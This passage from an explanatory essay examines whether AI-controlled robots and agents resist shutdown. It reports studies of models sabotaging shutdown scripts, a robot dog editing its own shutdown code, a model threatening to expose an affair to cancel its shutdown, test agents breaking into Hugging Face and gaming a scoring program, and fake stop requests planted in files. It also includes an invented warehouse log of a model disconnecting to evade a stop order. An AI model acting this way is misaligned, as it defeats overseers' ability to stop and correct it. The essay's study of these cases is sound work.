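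Rajamanoharan and Nanda think the results point to a risk of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions, and are not strong evidence of a model following its own agenda. They also found signs that the model treated the situation as a possible test. Its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant trials with the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant trials where it had been told to allow shutdown. A model that treats a shutdown message as part of a puzzle may behave differently when a real technician sends one.

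A reader commented under the post that a clear instruction might outweigh the model's reason to resist without removing it. One of the authors replied that following instructions and trying to finish the assigned task were enough to explain the results. He accepted that a more general tendency towards self-preservation might exist, but no longer counted this experiment as evidence for it.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The patrol example predicts that a machine will resist when its task is unfinished and obedience has little weight, and will stop once the task is done or obedience outweighs it. Gemini's results follow this pattern. If the model valued its own existence, the warning about a replacement model should have changed its behavior, but the warning had no effect. The experiments are therefore evidence against a wish to survive, but they fit Omohundro's argument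 well. Calling the instructions ambiguous amounts to saying that the model had to work out for itself how much weight to give obedience.

Clearer instructions help, but not reliably. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's environment, the other team's clarified instructions worked less well than the pair's own, although both versions seem clear to a human reader. Someone rushing to press a robot's stop button also has no time to rewrite its instructions.

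BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, published a participant's independent one-week replication that supports both teams' findings. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original study. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs. The sample is small, so that result is still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to 3%.

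Thorstad calls the original experiment a single study of a single task in which resistance did no significant harm. He also thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for trials with the instruction in the user's message, where GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied, but less fair for those with it in the system prompt, where o4-mini resisted nearly a quarter of the time. His caution about catastrophes is reasonable, but the studies show that several leading models could resist under ordinary-looking instructions.

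Newer models did better in a broader test, although it differs from the earlier ones, so the results can't show a trend. In October 2026, *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, reported 63,000 tests of seven models that were partway through coding work when a stop request arrived. The models could check whether the request came from an authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third. The worst single result was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. Two of the three sets also used recorded sessions in which the models' commands had no effect.

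In most of the failures on those two sets, the model issued its next work command as if nobody had asked it to stop, rather than resorting to sabotage. That may be resistance or only inattention. Some of the stated reasons do resemble the patrol example. In 22% of the failures on the third set, the model's explanation put the task first, and in 39% it called the request suspicious. When one model, Kimi K3, was warned to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry. On the set taken from real developers' sessions, most of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine.

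When the models had no way to check who was asking, Qwen's failure rate on the third set rose to 47.5%, and another model, Fable 5, went from zero to 23%. But models that obey readily can also be fooled. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32, and Qwen for none. A robot in a public place would face the same trade-off, because anyone can shout "stop" or hold up a sign. A physical emergency button partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to prove their identity before pressing it and a false stop usually only delays the work.

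### The robot dog

Palisade Research tested whether a language model controlling a robot dog would resist being shut down. The model's task was to patrol a room containing a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot, the model detected a person pressing the button and took steps to prevent the shutdown. It did so in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

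A result of 3 in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the physical and simulated results may be due to chance. In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it, much as in the purely digital experiments.

The robot dog is the clearest case so far of a physical robot resisting people, and it fits the goal-based explanation. The model had an unfinished patrol, could see the button and its label, and resisted the shutdown without acting against the person who pressed the button. DeepMind's comparison would help test this explanation here. If the model left the button alone whenever its patrol was already over, that would strengthen the case that it resisted because of the task.

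The trial also gave the model an opportunity to resist shutdown that a product need not provide. The button worked through software that the model could access, and the shutdown did not take effect until the next action. A switch that cuts power directly to the motors would leave the model no time to respond and nothing to interfere with. However, a legged robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto somebody, so an engineer might prefer a controlled stop. A simple program that the model cannot change could carry out that stop.

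### The vacuum cleaner that wrote a musical

A model that resists shutdown in a test might still be too clumsy to cause much trouble when it controls a robot in a building. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested this practical competence in *Butter-Bench*, a study for Andon Labs, a company that studies AI systems running real-world tasks. They put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot, built on a robot vacuum base, that had a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. Its main job was to fetch butter in an office. They split this job into six tasks, such as finding a delivery, working out which bag held the butter and waiting until the recipient had taken it.

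The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials. Three people who controlled the same robot remotely, without knowing the office or the tasks beforehand, averaged 95%. Every model failed the task in which the robot had to detect that the recipient had left their usual place. The models succeeded in only 10% of their attempts at the waiting task. Grok 4 announced a delivery and began returning to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

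The models sometimes failed to recognise stairs, and one went over the edge while trying to get close enough to photograph them as a warning. An observer could mistake some of these failures for defiance, because a robot that drives off a staircase seems reckless and one that leaves while someone is still reaching for the butter seems rude. Each model had only five attempts at each task, and newer models may do better. But poor navigation offers little protection against the kind of resistance seen in the robot dog, because a model can interfere with a shutdown without crossing a room.

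The most dramatic incident occurred during early development, when the robot's battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model in control, kept receiving the instruction to dock and kept failing. Its output grew into pages of jokes and theatrical distress, including the line "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS", a quotation from the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an invented therapy session about docking anxiety, and a musical with its own reviews.

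The robot was still trying to return to its dock, as people had asked, but a broken charger prevented it, so its behaviour wasn't a rebellion. The text doesn't show that the model was afraid, either. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about frightened and rebellious machines, and a long series of identical failures resembles the setting for such a story. The model also wrote parody theatre reviews, which would be an unusual way to express terror. The text would look the same if the model had no feelings, so it isn't evidence of any, though it doesn't prove that the model had none. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

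Fiction affected the robot's actions in at least one case. When someone asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to "pass the butter", it recognised the request from a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a robot learns that passing butter is its only purpose. The model responded with the cartoon robot's despairing reply, a statement that it was not that robot and an offer to help with something else. It declined the order, apparently because it interpreted the words as a joke.

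The incident with the broken dock also prompted the researchers to run a test. They made the models believe the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 refused to share the screen's contents but gave the laptop's location. Sharrock and colleagues think Claude may not have realised the material was confidential, in which case it might have sent the picture even with a full battery. The test is therefore weak evidence that either model would break rules to keep itself running.

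### From the laboratory to robots in use

Nobody seems to have published a count of deployed robots controlled by language models. The International Federation of Robotics classifies robots by task, such as cleaning or transport, not by what controls them. Its count of humanoid sales isn't a good substitute, because people operate some humanoids remotely and language models can also control wheeled robots.

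Sharrock and colleagues name Google DeepMind and Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, among the leading companies that do use such models. In 2025, robotics companies were using language models for planning that were much smaller than the most capable ones available, partly because small models respond faster. Figure's model had 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The most capable models resisted most in the maths experiment, but Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model by current standards, had the highest failure rate in the *ShutdownMod* tests. Its most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, not that its task mattered more. A small model may be less likely to devise a way around a shutdown, but also less likely to understand that an order is genuine.

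The argument applies to a robot in use only if its controlling program represents the stop order and its consequences, has some way to interfere, and gives finishing the task more weight than obeying. Most industrial robots probably don't meet the first condition. The planning model in a humanoid may meet it, and safety then depends on the other two, which vary with each manufacturer's design and instructions.

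Software agents, which have no body, have already gone further than the laboratory results suggested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how the agents coordinated the break-in over several days through a message board nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board. They had found a way to cheat on a hacking test and then worked together to make the scoring program accept it. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

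This supports Omohundro's broader claim that a system pursuing a goal may treat restrictions as obstacles. It doesn't directly test his claim about the off switch, because the agents weren't trying to avoid shutdown. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, but the evidence they describe suggests the agents were aiming for a test score. The agents harmed Hugging Face, a real company, without any sign of hostility towards it.

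The incident makes it harder to dismiss the robot dog as an artificial puzzle, because it shows that AI systems can ignore limits outside the environment their testers intended. It is weaker evidence of how often a robot would do so, because the agents were doing hacking exercises, in large numbers and with the computer access that such work requires. A cleaning robot normally has a much narrower job, and its maker can restrict its access to match. But if the maker gives a similar model broad access to a building's computers as well as control of the robot's motors, the fact that the Hugging Face agents had no bodies is little reassurance.

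## What would count as resistance or hostility, and what evidence could show it

The model controlling Palisade's robot dog altered code so that a button would not switch the dog off. One explanation is that the model wanted to finish its patrol and believed the button would prevent that. Another is that a program trained to predict text produced text that other software executed. Both explanations fit the events of the trial, so people who agree about those events can still disagree about whether the robot resisted anyone.

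### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended explaining what machines do, as well as what people do, in terms of beliefs and desires. Taking his "intentional stance" means predicting what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires that suit its situation and assuming that it will act sensibly on them. Dennett calls a thing an intentional system if this method works well for predicting and explaining its behavior.

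Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had recently won a game against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue captured a pawn elsewhere on the board. The natural explanation is that it had calculated that there was enough time to do so. Dennett credited the move to Deep Blue rather than to its chief designer, who would never have dared to play it.

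HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it. A court must find a guilty mind to convict someone of murder, but Dennett pointed out that the killer need only have purposes and beliefs, and need not feel guilt or anything else. He thought many existing programs had simple versions of both. He set a higher standard for moral responsibility, which also requires an agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. The chess computer Deep Blue showed little sign of these.

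Dennett thought that HAL might meet this standard and still have an excuse, such as a breakdown, something like brainwashing, or self-defence. He ends by quoting Arthur C. Clarke's novel, in which HAL decides to remove the source of its frustrations "without rancor--but without pity". In the terms used here, HAL's killings would be resistance but not hostility.

The usual objection is that successfully predicting a machine's behavior by assigning it aims doesn't prove that it has them. Someone could predict that a humanoid's elbow will push back against a hand by saying that the elbow "wants" to reach its target angle. They could predict the same push more exactly from the controller's equation, without referring to wants. The philosopher John Searle called such cases "as-if" intentionality, in the sense that water runs downhill as if it were trying to reach the bottom. The AI researcher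 Murray Shanahan has warned against casually using words such as "believes" and "intends" for language models.

Dennett answered that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable in this way, so there is no further fact to discover. Investigators don't have to settle this dispute, because different claims about a machine's aims predict different behaviour. They can test such claims by asking what the machine would have done if one thing had been different. For example, the elbow treats a hand the same way as a shelf, which is evidence against the claim that it wants to hurt the person holding it.

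### A definition of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this question into mathematics. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the idea for AI systems. In a simplified form of their definition, an agent that chooses action *a* intends outcome *o* if there is some other action *a′* for which

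$$EU(a) \le EU(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed})$$

*EU* is expected value by the agent's own standard. If the agent could get *o* anyway, it would have no reason to prefer *a*.

Suppose the warehouse robot's model assigns a value of 1 to each delivered bin. Blocking a stop order subtracts 0.1 for the time it takes but lets the robot deliver the last two bins, so blocking is worth 1.9. Obeying is worth 0. The table shows what obeying would be worth if the model could predict one particular result of blocking with certainty.

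| Guaranteed result | Value of obeying | Did the model intend this result? |
|---|---|---|
| Both bins arrive | 2 | Yes |
| The robot keeps running | 2 | Yes, because it can then deliver the bins |
| A packer has to wait for the robot to pass | 0 | No, this is a side effect |

The model therefore intends to keep the robot running even though it places no value on running for its own sake. Ward and colleagues reach the same result for an imaginary coffee-fetching robot. The robot intends to get the beans, operate the coffee machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before the coffee arrives.

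An agent can also have several reasons for one action. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is at the same table, but her death makes no difference to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. If Louis wants both dead, however, guaranteeing only one death still leaves him a reason to plant it, so the simple test wrongly implies that he intended neither. The full definitions therefore allow several outcomes to be guaranteed together, and use the smallest set that removes the agent's reason to act. Similarly, a robot scored on both deliveries and hours of operation might keep blocking the order after the bins had arrived.

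Ward and colleagues also don't count lucky outcomes as intended. If a packer faints before he can press the stop button, the robot benefits, but it did not intend him to faint unless it believed it could make him faint.

The definition covers harm intended either as a means or as an end, so it does not separate resistance from hostility. Under it, the drone in Tucker Hamilton's hypothetical story intends to kill its operator, even though the death is only a means. Testing whether a machine wants a death for its own sake would require guaranteeing the result the death was meant to achieve, then seeing whether the machine still tried to kill.

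The same check would apply to an experiment that Thorstad describes. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This condition suggests that hurting the supervisor was a means of avoiding shutdown. The evidence would be stronger if the threats disappeared when no shutdown was planned.

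### Testing intention from behaviour

Nobody can determine a robot's values just by inspecting its hardware, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does.

Researchers have studied which outcome a program is pursuing in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One program, trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, seemed to be going for the coin. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behavior. Another program, trained with coins in varied places, changed course for the coin. The two could look identical on a level with the coin at the far right, so watching a robot in one familiar situation may not show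 which outcome it is pursuing.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may attribute intentions to anything that adapts, which covers a very broad range of systems. Applied loosely, it would make even a thermostat seem to intend a warm room, since it stops heating when the sun warms the room instead. They think the definition suits a system better the more closely its behaviour resembles rational pursuit of a goal. Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence of an aim.

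### A ladder of tests

A robot resists an order to stop, in the sense used here, only if the order affects whatever chooses the robot's actions, the chosen action helps prevent the stop, and the robot chooses it for that reason. These conditions suggest four tests, each of which rules out some ordinary explanations.

| Test | What a pass helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| The machine registers the instruction | A lost message, a dead sensor, or a program with no information about people |
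| It acts against the instruction | A slow response, or work that continues through inattention |
| It changes its means when blocked | A single fault or reflex that happens to prevent the stop |
| It stops resisting when its goal is otherwise met | A stuck routine that has nothing to do with the goal |

A machine that passes all four tests is very probably resisting in order to reach that goal. Failing a later test is less informative than failing an earlier one. A robot whose first method has been blocked may have no other method. One that keeps resisting after its task is done may be broken or have another goal, such as staying in operation.

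Hostility requires evidence that the robot aims to harm a person. It would have to pursue the harm even when it gained nothing else from it, and adjust its movements as the person moved. Rebellion requires evidence that the robot rejects people's authority, and the most useful test is an order that doesn't interfere with its task. A robot that blocks "stop" but obeys "switch on your warning light" is protecting its task. If it refuses both because it doesn't accept that the staff have a right to command it, it is rebelling.

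On Dennett's view, a machine has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour, so none of the four tests for resistance requires consciousness. Ward and colleagues also leave consciousness out of their behavioural definition. Searle thought that real beliefs and desires depend on consciousness, so for him an unconscious machine that passed every test would only be acting as if it resisted.

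Hostility, as defined here, requires an aim but not a feeling. People who use the word to mean felt hatred would also need evidence that the robot was conscious, which a record of its movements can't provide. To rebel, a robot must represent people as claiming a right to give orders, but it doesn't have to feel resentful about that. Dennett's further requirement, that the robot have beliefs about its own beliefs, matters for whether anyone could blame it.

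### Applying the tests to a stop order

The log below is invented. It comes from the warehouse robot on the afternoon when it blocked a stop order.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Command received from shift supervisor, identity confirmed: "Stop now" |
| 14:02:08 | Model's decision: mark the command as completed without stopping. Stated reason: "Two bins outstanding" |
| 14:02:09 | Wheel motors: commanded speed 0.8 m/s, actual speed 0.8 m/s |
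| 14:02:31 | Supervisor removes the model's permission to edit commands and sends "Stop now" again |
| 14:02:33 | Model's decision: disconnect from the command network. Stated reason: "Avoid interruption" |
| 14:04:50 | Second bin delivered. Model reconnects and stops the robot |

The entry at 14:02:07 shows only that the message reached the robot. The model's decision a second later refers to that specific command, which shows that the model had processed it. The model also acted against the order by marking it as completed. If it had only kept driving, it could have missed the command. The motor entry rules out a runaway wheel, because the wheels were turning at the speed the program had commanded.

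When the supervisor blocked the model's first method, the model used another. Warehouse robots also lose their network connections by accident, such as when they are behind steel racks, but an accidental loss would not normally follow a recorded decision to disconnect.

The final entry fits the idea that the model was protecting its deliveries, but doesn't prove it. The robot finished the job itself, and it might have been programmed to reconnect after every delivery. A better test would repeat the afternoon with another robot bringing the last two bins just before the order arrived. If the model then stopped at once, it had probably blocked the order the first time because of the bins.

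Nothing in the log suggests hostility. People appear in it only as senders of commands, and the robot never leaves its route. The log doesn't show whether the robot was rebelling, because every order the supervisor sent would have interrupted its work.

### Applying the tests to three real cases

The same tests give quite different results for the die-casting robot, the Uber car and the robot dog.

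| Test | Die-casting death, 1984 | Uber crash, 2018 | Robot dog trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered an instruction to stop | No. Nobody gave one before the robot struck | No. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact | Yes. The model saw somebody press the button |
| Acted against it | No | No | Yes, in 3 of 10 physical trials |
| Changed its means when blocked | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unresolved |
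| Stopped resisting when its goal was otherwise met | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unresolved |
| Aimed at harming a person | No. Its program had no information about the man | No. It planned to avoid her or slow down | No sign of it |
| Rejected people's authority | No | No | No sign of it |

According to the table, neither death involved resistance, because the die-casting robot could not represent an order and the Uber car did not receive one in time to disobey it.

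The robot dog passes the two lower tests. In Palisade Research's simulations, the model controlling it also resisted less often when told to allow shutdown, whereas a broken switch would fail just as often regardless of instructions. The upper tests would show whether the model was persistently pursuing its patrol or had made a single odd choice.

### A flight recorder for robots

Real incidents rarely leave a log as useful as the invented one. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They call it an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical not to have one.

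*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is a draft standard for a robot data recorder. The recorder would store time-stamped records of what the robot sensed, the commands it received, what it decided and how it moved. For each motor, the draft has separate fields for the position the program set and the position the motor reached.

If the robot's commanded and measured positions differ, investigators should look for a mechanical fault or an outside push. If they match, investigators can look at the source of the command, which may be the balance controller, the operator or a model. Another field in the log holds a code for the robot's decision and the reason for it.

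The draft has some gaps:

- The time and some bookkeeping fields are compulsory, but every field for what the robot sensed, did or decided is optional. A recorder could comply and still be useless to an investigator.
- No field is specifically for a remote operator's movements of a joystick or handset. A manufacturer could put them in a field that the draft leaves open.
- When the memory fills up, new records overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, but some car recorders keep only 30 seconds, so a robot that stays switched on after an incident could erase the evidence.

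Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, which prevents the recorder from interfering with the robot but doesn't stop the robot from sending false data. The draft gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. This can reveal accidental damage, but a program able to edit the record could also calculate a new checksum. That matters for language models with broad access, since the robot dog's model edited the code for its own shutdown. A recorder would be safer if the model could add new entries but not change or delete existing ones.

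*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) also recommends recording the internal states of the part of a robot that makes ethical decisions, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong choice. This is realistic for a program that checks explicit rules, but a neural network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and having all of them would not by itself explain a decision.

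### Operators and witnesses

A command log shows what an operator's equipment sent, which may differ from what the operator meant. Schoonover and colleagues describe a worker operating a remote-controlled demolition robot with the controller at his waist. While moving a power cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which then moved and pinned him against a wall. The log would have shown an ordinary movement command. Investigators would have needed his account or a video to learn that he had sent it by accident.

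Witnesses can also misread a robot. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. A paramedic sees the robot wandering aimlessly. Its black box shows that it had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's sensor network and was getting bad data from its own sensors, which a cleaner had almost certainly damaged by wiping the robot with disinfectant. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably hadn't understood the problem. Someone relying only on the paramedic's account might have concluded that the robot was indifferent to her.

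In aviation, investigators may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people. A similar rule for robots might encourage hidden operators to admit mistakes. The rule would probably be harder to arrange after a deliberate attack, when the police would want the same records.

### Changing one thing at a time

Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis. Investigators list the events that led to an accident, including things that should have happened but didn't, and draw a graph of what caused what. They check each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Rose's fall and the missed alarm are separate outcomes, and the robot contributed only to the missed alarm.

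With a machine, investigators can sometimes actually run this check. For example, they can have a factory arm repeat its cycle with nobody in the cell. A language model is harder to replay because it may respond differently to identical inputs, so investigators have to compare how often the behavior occurs under each condition.

Suppose the robot dog's true rate of resistance is 30%, and researchers repeat the trial with the patrol already finished. Even if finishing the patrol makes no difference, there is about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of no resistance in five trials and about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) in ten. Five trials without resistance would therefore be weak evidence that the unfinished patrol caused the resistance, and ten would be fairly good evidence.

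Researchers also have to change only one thing at a time. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* did this fairly cleanly, strengthening the instruction to allow shutdown step by step while keeping the task the same. Ward and colleagues describe a less successful attempt with GPT-4, which agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it, so either addition could have caused the refusal.

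By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 originally intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the text's subject until the user named it. It may instead have recognised the subject all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. In the warehouse, actually delivering the bins would be a cleaner test than telling the model that somebody had delivered them, because the message might make the model suspect a trick.

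### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can use this text to decide what to test. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana", and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. Once the user said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana", as one would predict from its stated plan.

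A model's written reasoning is credible when it matches the model's behaviour. On its own, the reasoning is just more output from the same model and may not describe what caused the action. A model might write "two bins outstanding" because that is a plausible thing for a delivery robot to write, and it might leave out the real cause. If the model still blocks the stop order when there are no bins left, its stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

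Written reasoning can also mislead by omission. A robot could follow a person without ever mentioning people in its text, so the record of its movements would be better evidence than the text. A "reason" field in a black box has the same limits when a language model fills it in.

### Injury codes and incident databases

Even good evidence from single incidents is hard to combine, partly because injury data have no standard codes for robots, as Schoonover and colleagues point out. A standard code would make robot injuries easier to count, but it would not show why a robot moved unless someone also recorded what was controlling it.

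Incidents involving robots outside workplaces are even harder to track. Winfield and colleagues knew that a shopping-mall security robot had bruised a child's leg only because the national press reported it. Stories of robot attacks also tend to begin in press reports, so a database built from those reports can repeat the language of the headlines.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. An AI system writes at least some of the summaries, and a notice warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views. The entry *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, about a 2025 video from China, says that the robot "malfunctioned and attacked" someone and attributes the event to a programming or sensor error. It lists physical injury as a type of harm but notes that nobody reported an injury.

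*Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* similarly describes a robot that "unexpectedly attacked a customer" who had pushed it. It acknowledges that the robot may have been under remote control, but maintains that this doesn't affect its classification as an AI incident. That is defensible for a monitor meant to catch every possible danger, but the entry is nearly worthless as evidence of hostility because an investigator would mainly need to establish who was in control. Counting the monitor's search results for "attacked" would show how often its entries use the word, not how often robots were hostile.

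### What safety standards require

Cars have had a technical standard for event recorders since 2004, while standards for robots have focused on preventing injuries. Winfield and colleagues describe ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, as covering hazards such as battery charging, robot motion and incorrect autonomous decisions. They also cite a 2016 British guide that lists ethical hazards of robots, to which they wanted to add the lack of data logs.

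Existing standards have not fully covered humanoid robots in factories. According to a proposal submitted to ISO, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of robots moving around, the driverless truck standard excludes machines that actively balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Novanta, a company helping to draft a new standard, ISO 25785-1, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would put publication around mid-2028.

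ISO 25785-1 sets safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which the wording can still change. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records that a parallel project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026. Because the standard covers only industrial settings, it leaves out humanoids that perform at festivals or greet customers in shops, which are the ones most likely to appear in a viral video.

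The new standard's stated purpose is safe operation, and a robot can operate safely without recording who or what chose its movements. The standard would need a specific clause to require such records, and the draft's published scope does not guarantee one. Winfield and colleagues warned in 2020 that a family in Rose's position would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what had happened. Without a duty to record, someone kicked by a humanoid depends on the same goodwill to find out whether a person, a balance controller or a language model was responsible.

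## The humanoid robot videos of 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025, bystanders and security cameras have filmed humanoid robots kicking, hitting or lunging at people in parks, shops and laboratories. People who think robots have begun to rebel tend to cite these clips. Nobody seems to have published a command log for any of these incidents, so the evidence for each is mostly a few seconds of video and whatever the robot's owner or maker said afterwards.

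Most of the robots came from Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China. Its smaller model, the G1, weighs 35 kg and sells for about $13,500, according to Infobae's round-up of such incidents, *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). The H1 is about as tall as an adult man and weighs 47 kg.

### The lunge in Tianjin

At a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, a spectator held out a hand to an H1, and the robot lurched towards the crowd. TechSpot reports that security staff restrained it. Nobody reported an injury.

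The OECD's explanation is a programming or sensor error, which covers a large share of a robot's ordinary faults. In its entry, the OECD doesn't name anyone who examined the robot.

The clip can't show whether the robot had detected the outstretched hand, though the hand makes the lunge look like a response. People at the front of a crowd often reach towards a passing robot, so a hand would probably have been nearby whenever this one stumbled. A robot losing its balance also has to step quickly to catch itself, and a step towards the crowd would look like a lunge.

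### The robot on the frame

A security-camera clip that spread online in May 2025 shows what looks like an H1 hanging from a frame while two men talk beside it. The robot suddenly starts flailing its arms and legs and knocks a computer monitor to the floor, and the men dodge until one grabs the frame. Fox News reported that an X post calling this "the first robot rebellion in human history" drew 12 million views.

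According to heise's *Malfunction*, the engineers switched the robot off and nobody was hurt. Reporters could not identify the factory. TechSpot called the video undated and said Unitree had not commented on whether it was authentic.

Kurt Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, gave the most detailed explanation. He wrote that the men had tethered the robot by its head and that its balance software did not account for a tether. In his account, the sensors registered the pull as a continuous fall. The software kept trying to correct the fall, but the tether blocked the corrections, which became more and more violent.

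A little arithmetic shows how a balance controller could do this. The controller measures an error, such as the angle by which the torso leans away from upright, and commands a movement to reduce it. If each correction is *k* times the error, the next error is

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - k\,e_n = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With *k* at 0.5, an error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With *k* at 2.5, each correction overshoots, and the error goes from 1 degree to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, where a minus sign means the robot leans the other way. Any *k* above 2 makes the error grow.

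At 50 corrections a second, the error would pass 90 degrees after 12 corrections, or about a quarter of a second. Real motors respond more slowly and have limited force, so the robot would swing back and forth as hard as its motors allowed. To someone nearby, it would seem to go from stillness to thrashing without warning.

A tether could cause this because engineers normally choose the size of the corrections for a robot standing on the floor. If a command removes half the error when the robot is standing, but moves its body five times as far when it is hanging, the hanging robot would correct by 2.5 times the error. Alternatively, the tether could hold the torso at an angle that the motors can't change. Some controllers push harder the longer an error lasts, and these would keep increasing their force until something slipped.

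This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Knutsson attributed it to unnamed "engineers and robotics experts" and "investigators". heise described an error in the code as only the probable cause.

The tether can't be the whole explanation either, because engineers commonly hang robots from frames during tests, according to heise, and most of those tests presumably don't end this way. Futurism describes a G1 that kept its footing while a man jerked it around by a chain, and whose developers had trained its controller to cope with outside forces. A tethered robot's behaviour therefore depends on what its controller was built to handle.

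Infobae reports that, in what is apparently the same clip, the technicians had entered a command a few seconds before the robot moved. If so, they may have started a walking or dancing program while it was still hanging. A delayed command combined with an unstable controller could also have caused the movement.

In each of these explanations, the two men matter only because they were within reach. No report describes the robot following either of them, and it stopped when an engineer switched it off. Other robots have also thrashed with no apparent target. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists several that lost control, hit barriers or flailed during preparations for two events that August, and attributes this to technical failures.

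### Kicks that were part of the show

On 1 June 2026, a G1 robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at the Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang, in north-west China, when it spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over and fell. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that the boy was not seriously injured and that unnamed engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended".

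Gadget Review says the boy had wandered too close to the robot during a pre-scripted routine. The Ukrainian news site TSN reports that the robot staggered after the kick, recovered its balance and carried on with the show, which fits that explanation. But an operator could have triggered the kick, since the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists teleoperation among the systems that may have been involved.

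A pre-programmed kick hits whoever is standing in range because the program, like a factory arm's, stores a movement but no target. The controller adjusts the recorded joint angles only enough to keep the robot upright.

People nearby also have very little time to get out of the way. If the robot turns a full circle in half a second with its foot 0.7 metres from its centre, the foot moves at about 8.8 metres per second. By the time a person who needs a quarter of a second to react starts to move, the foot has travelled halfway round the circle.

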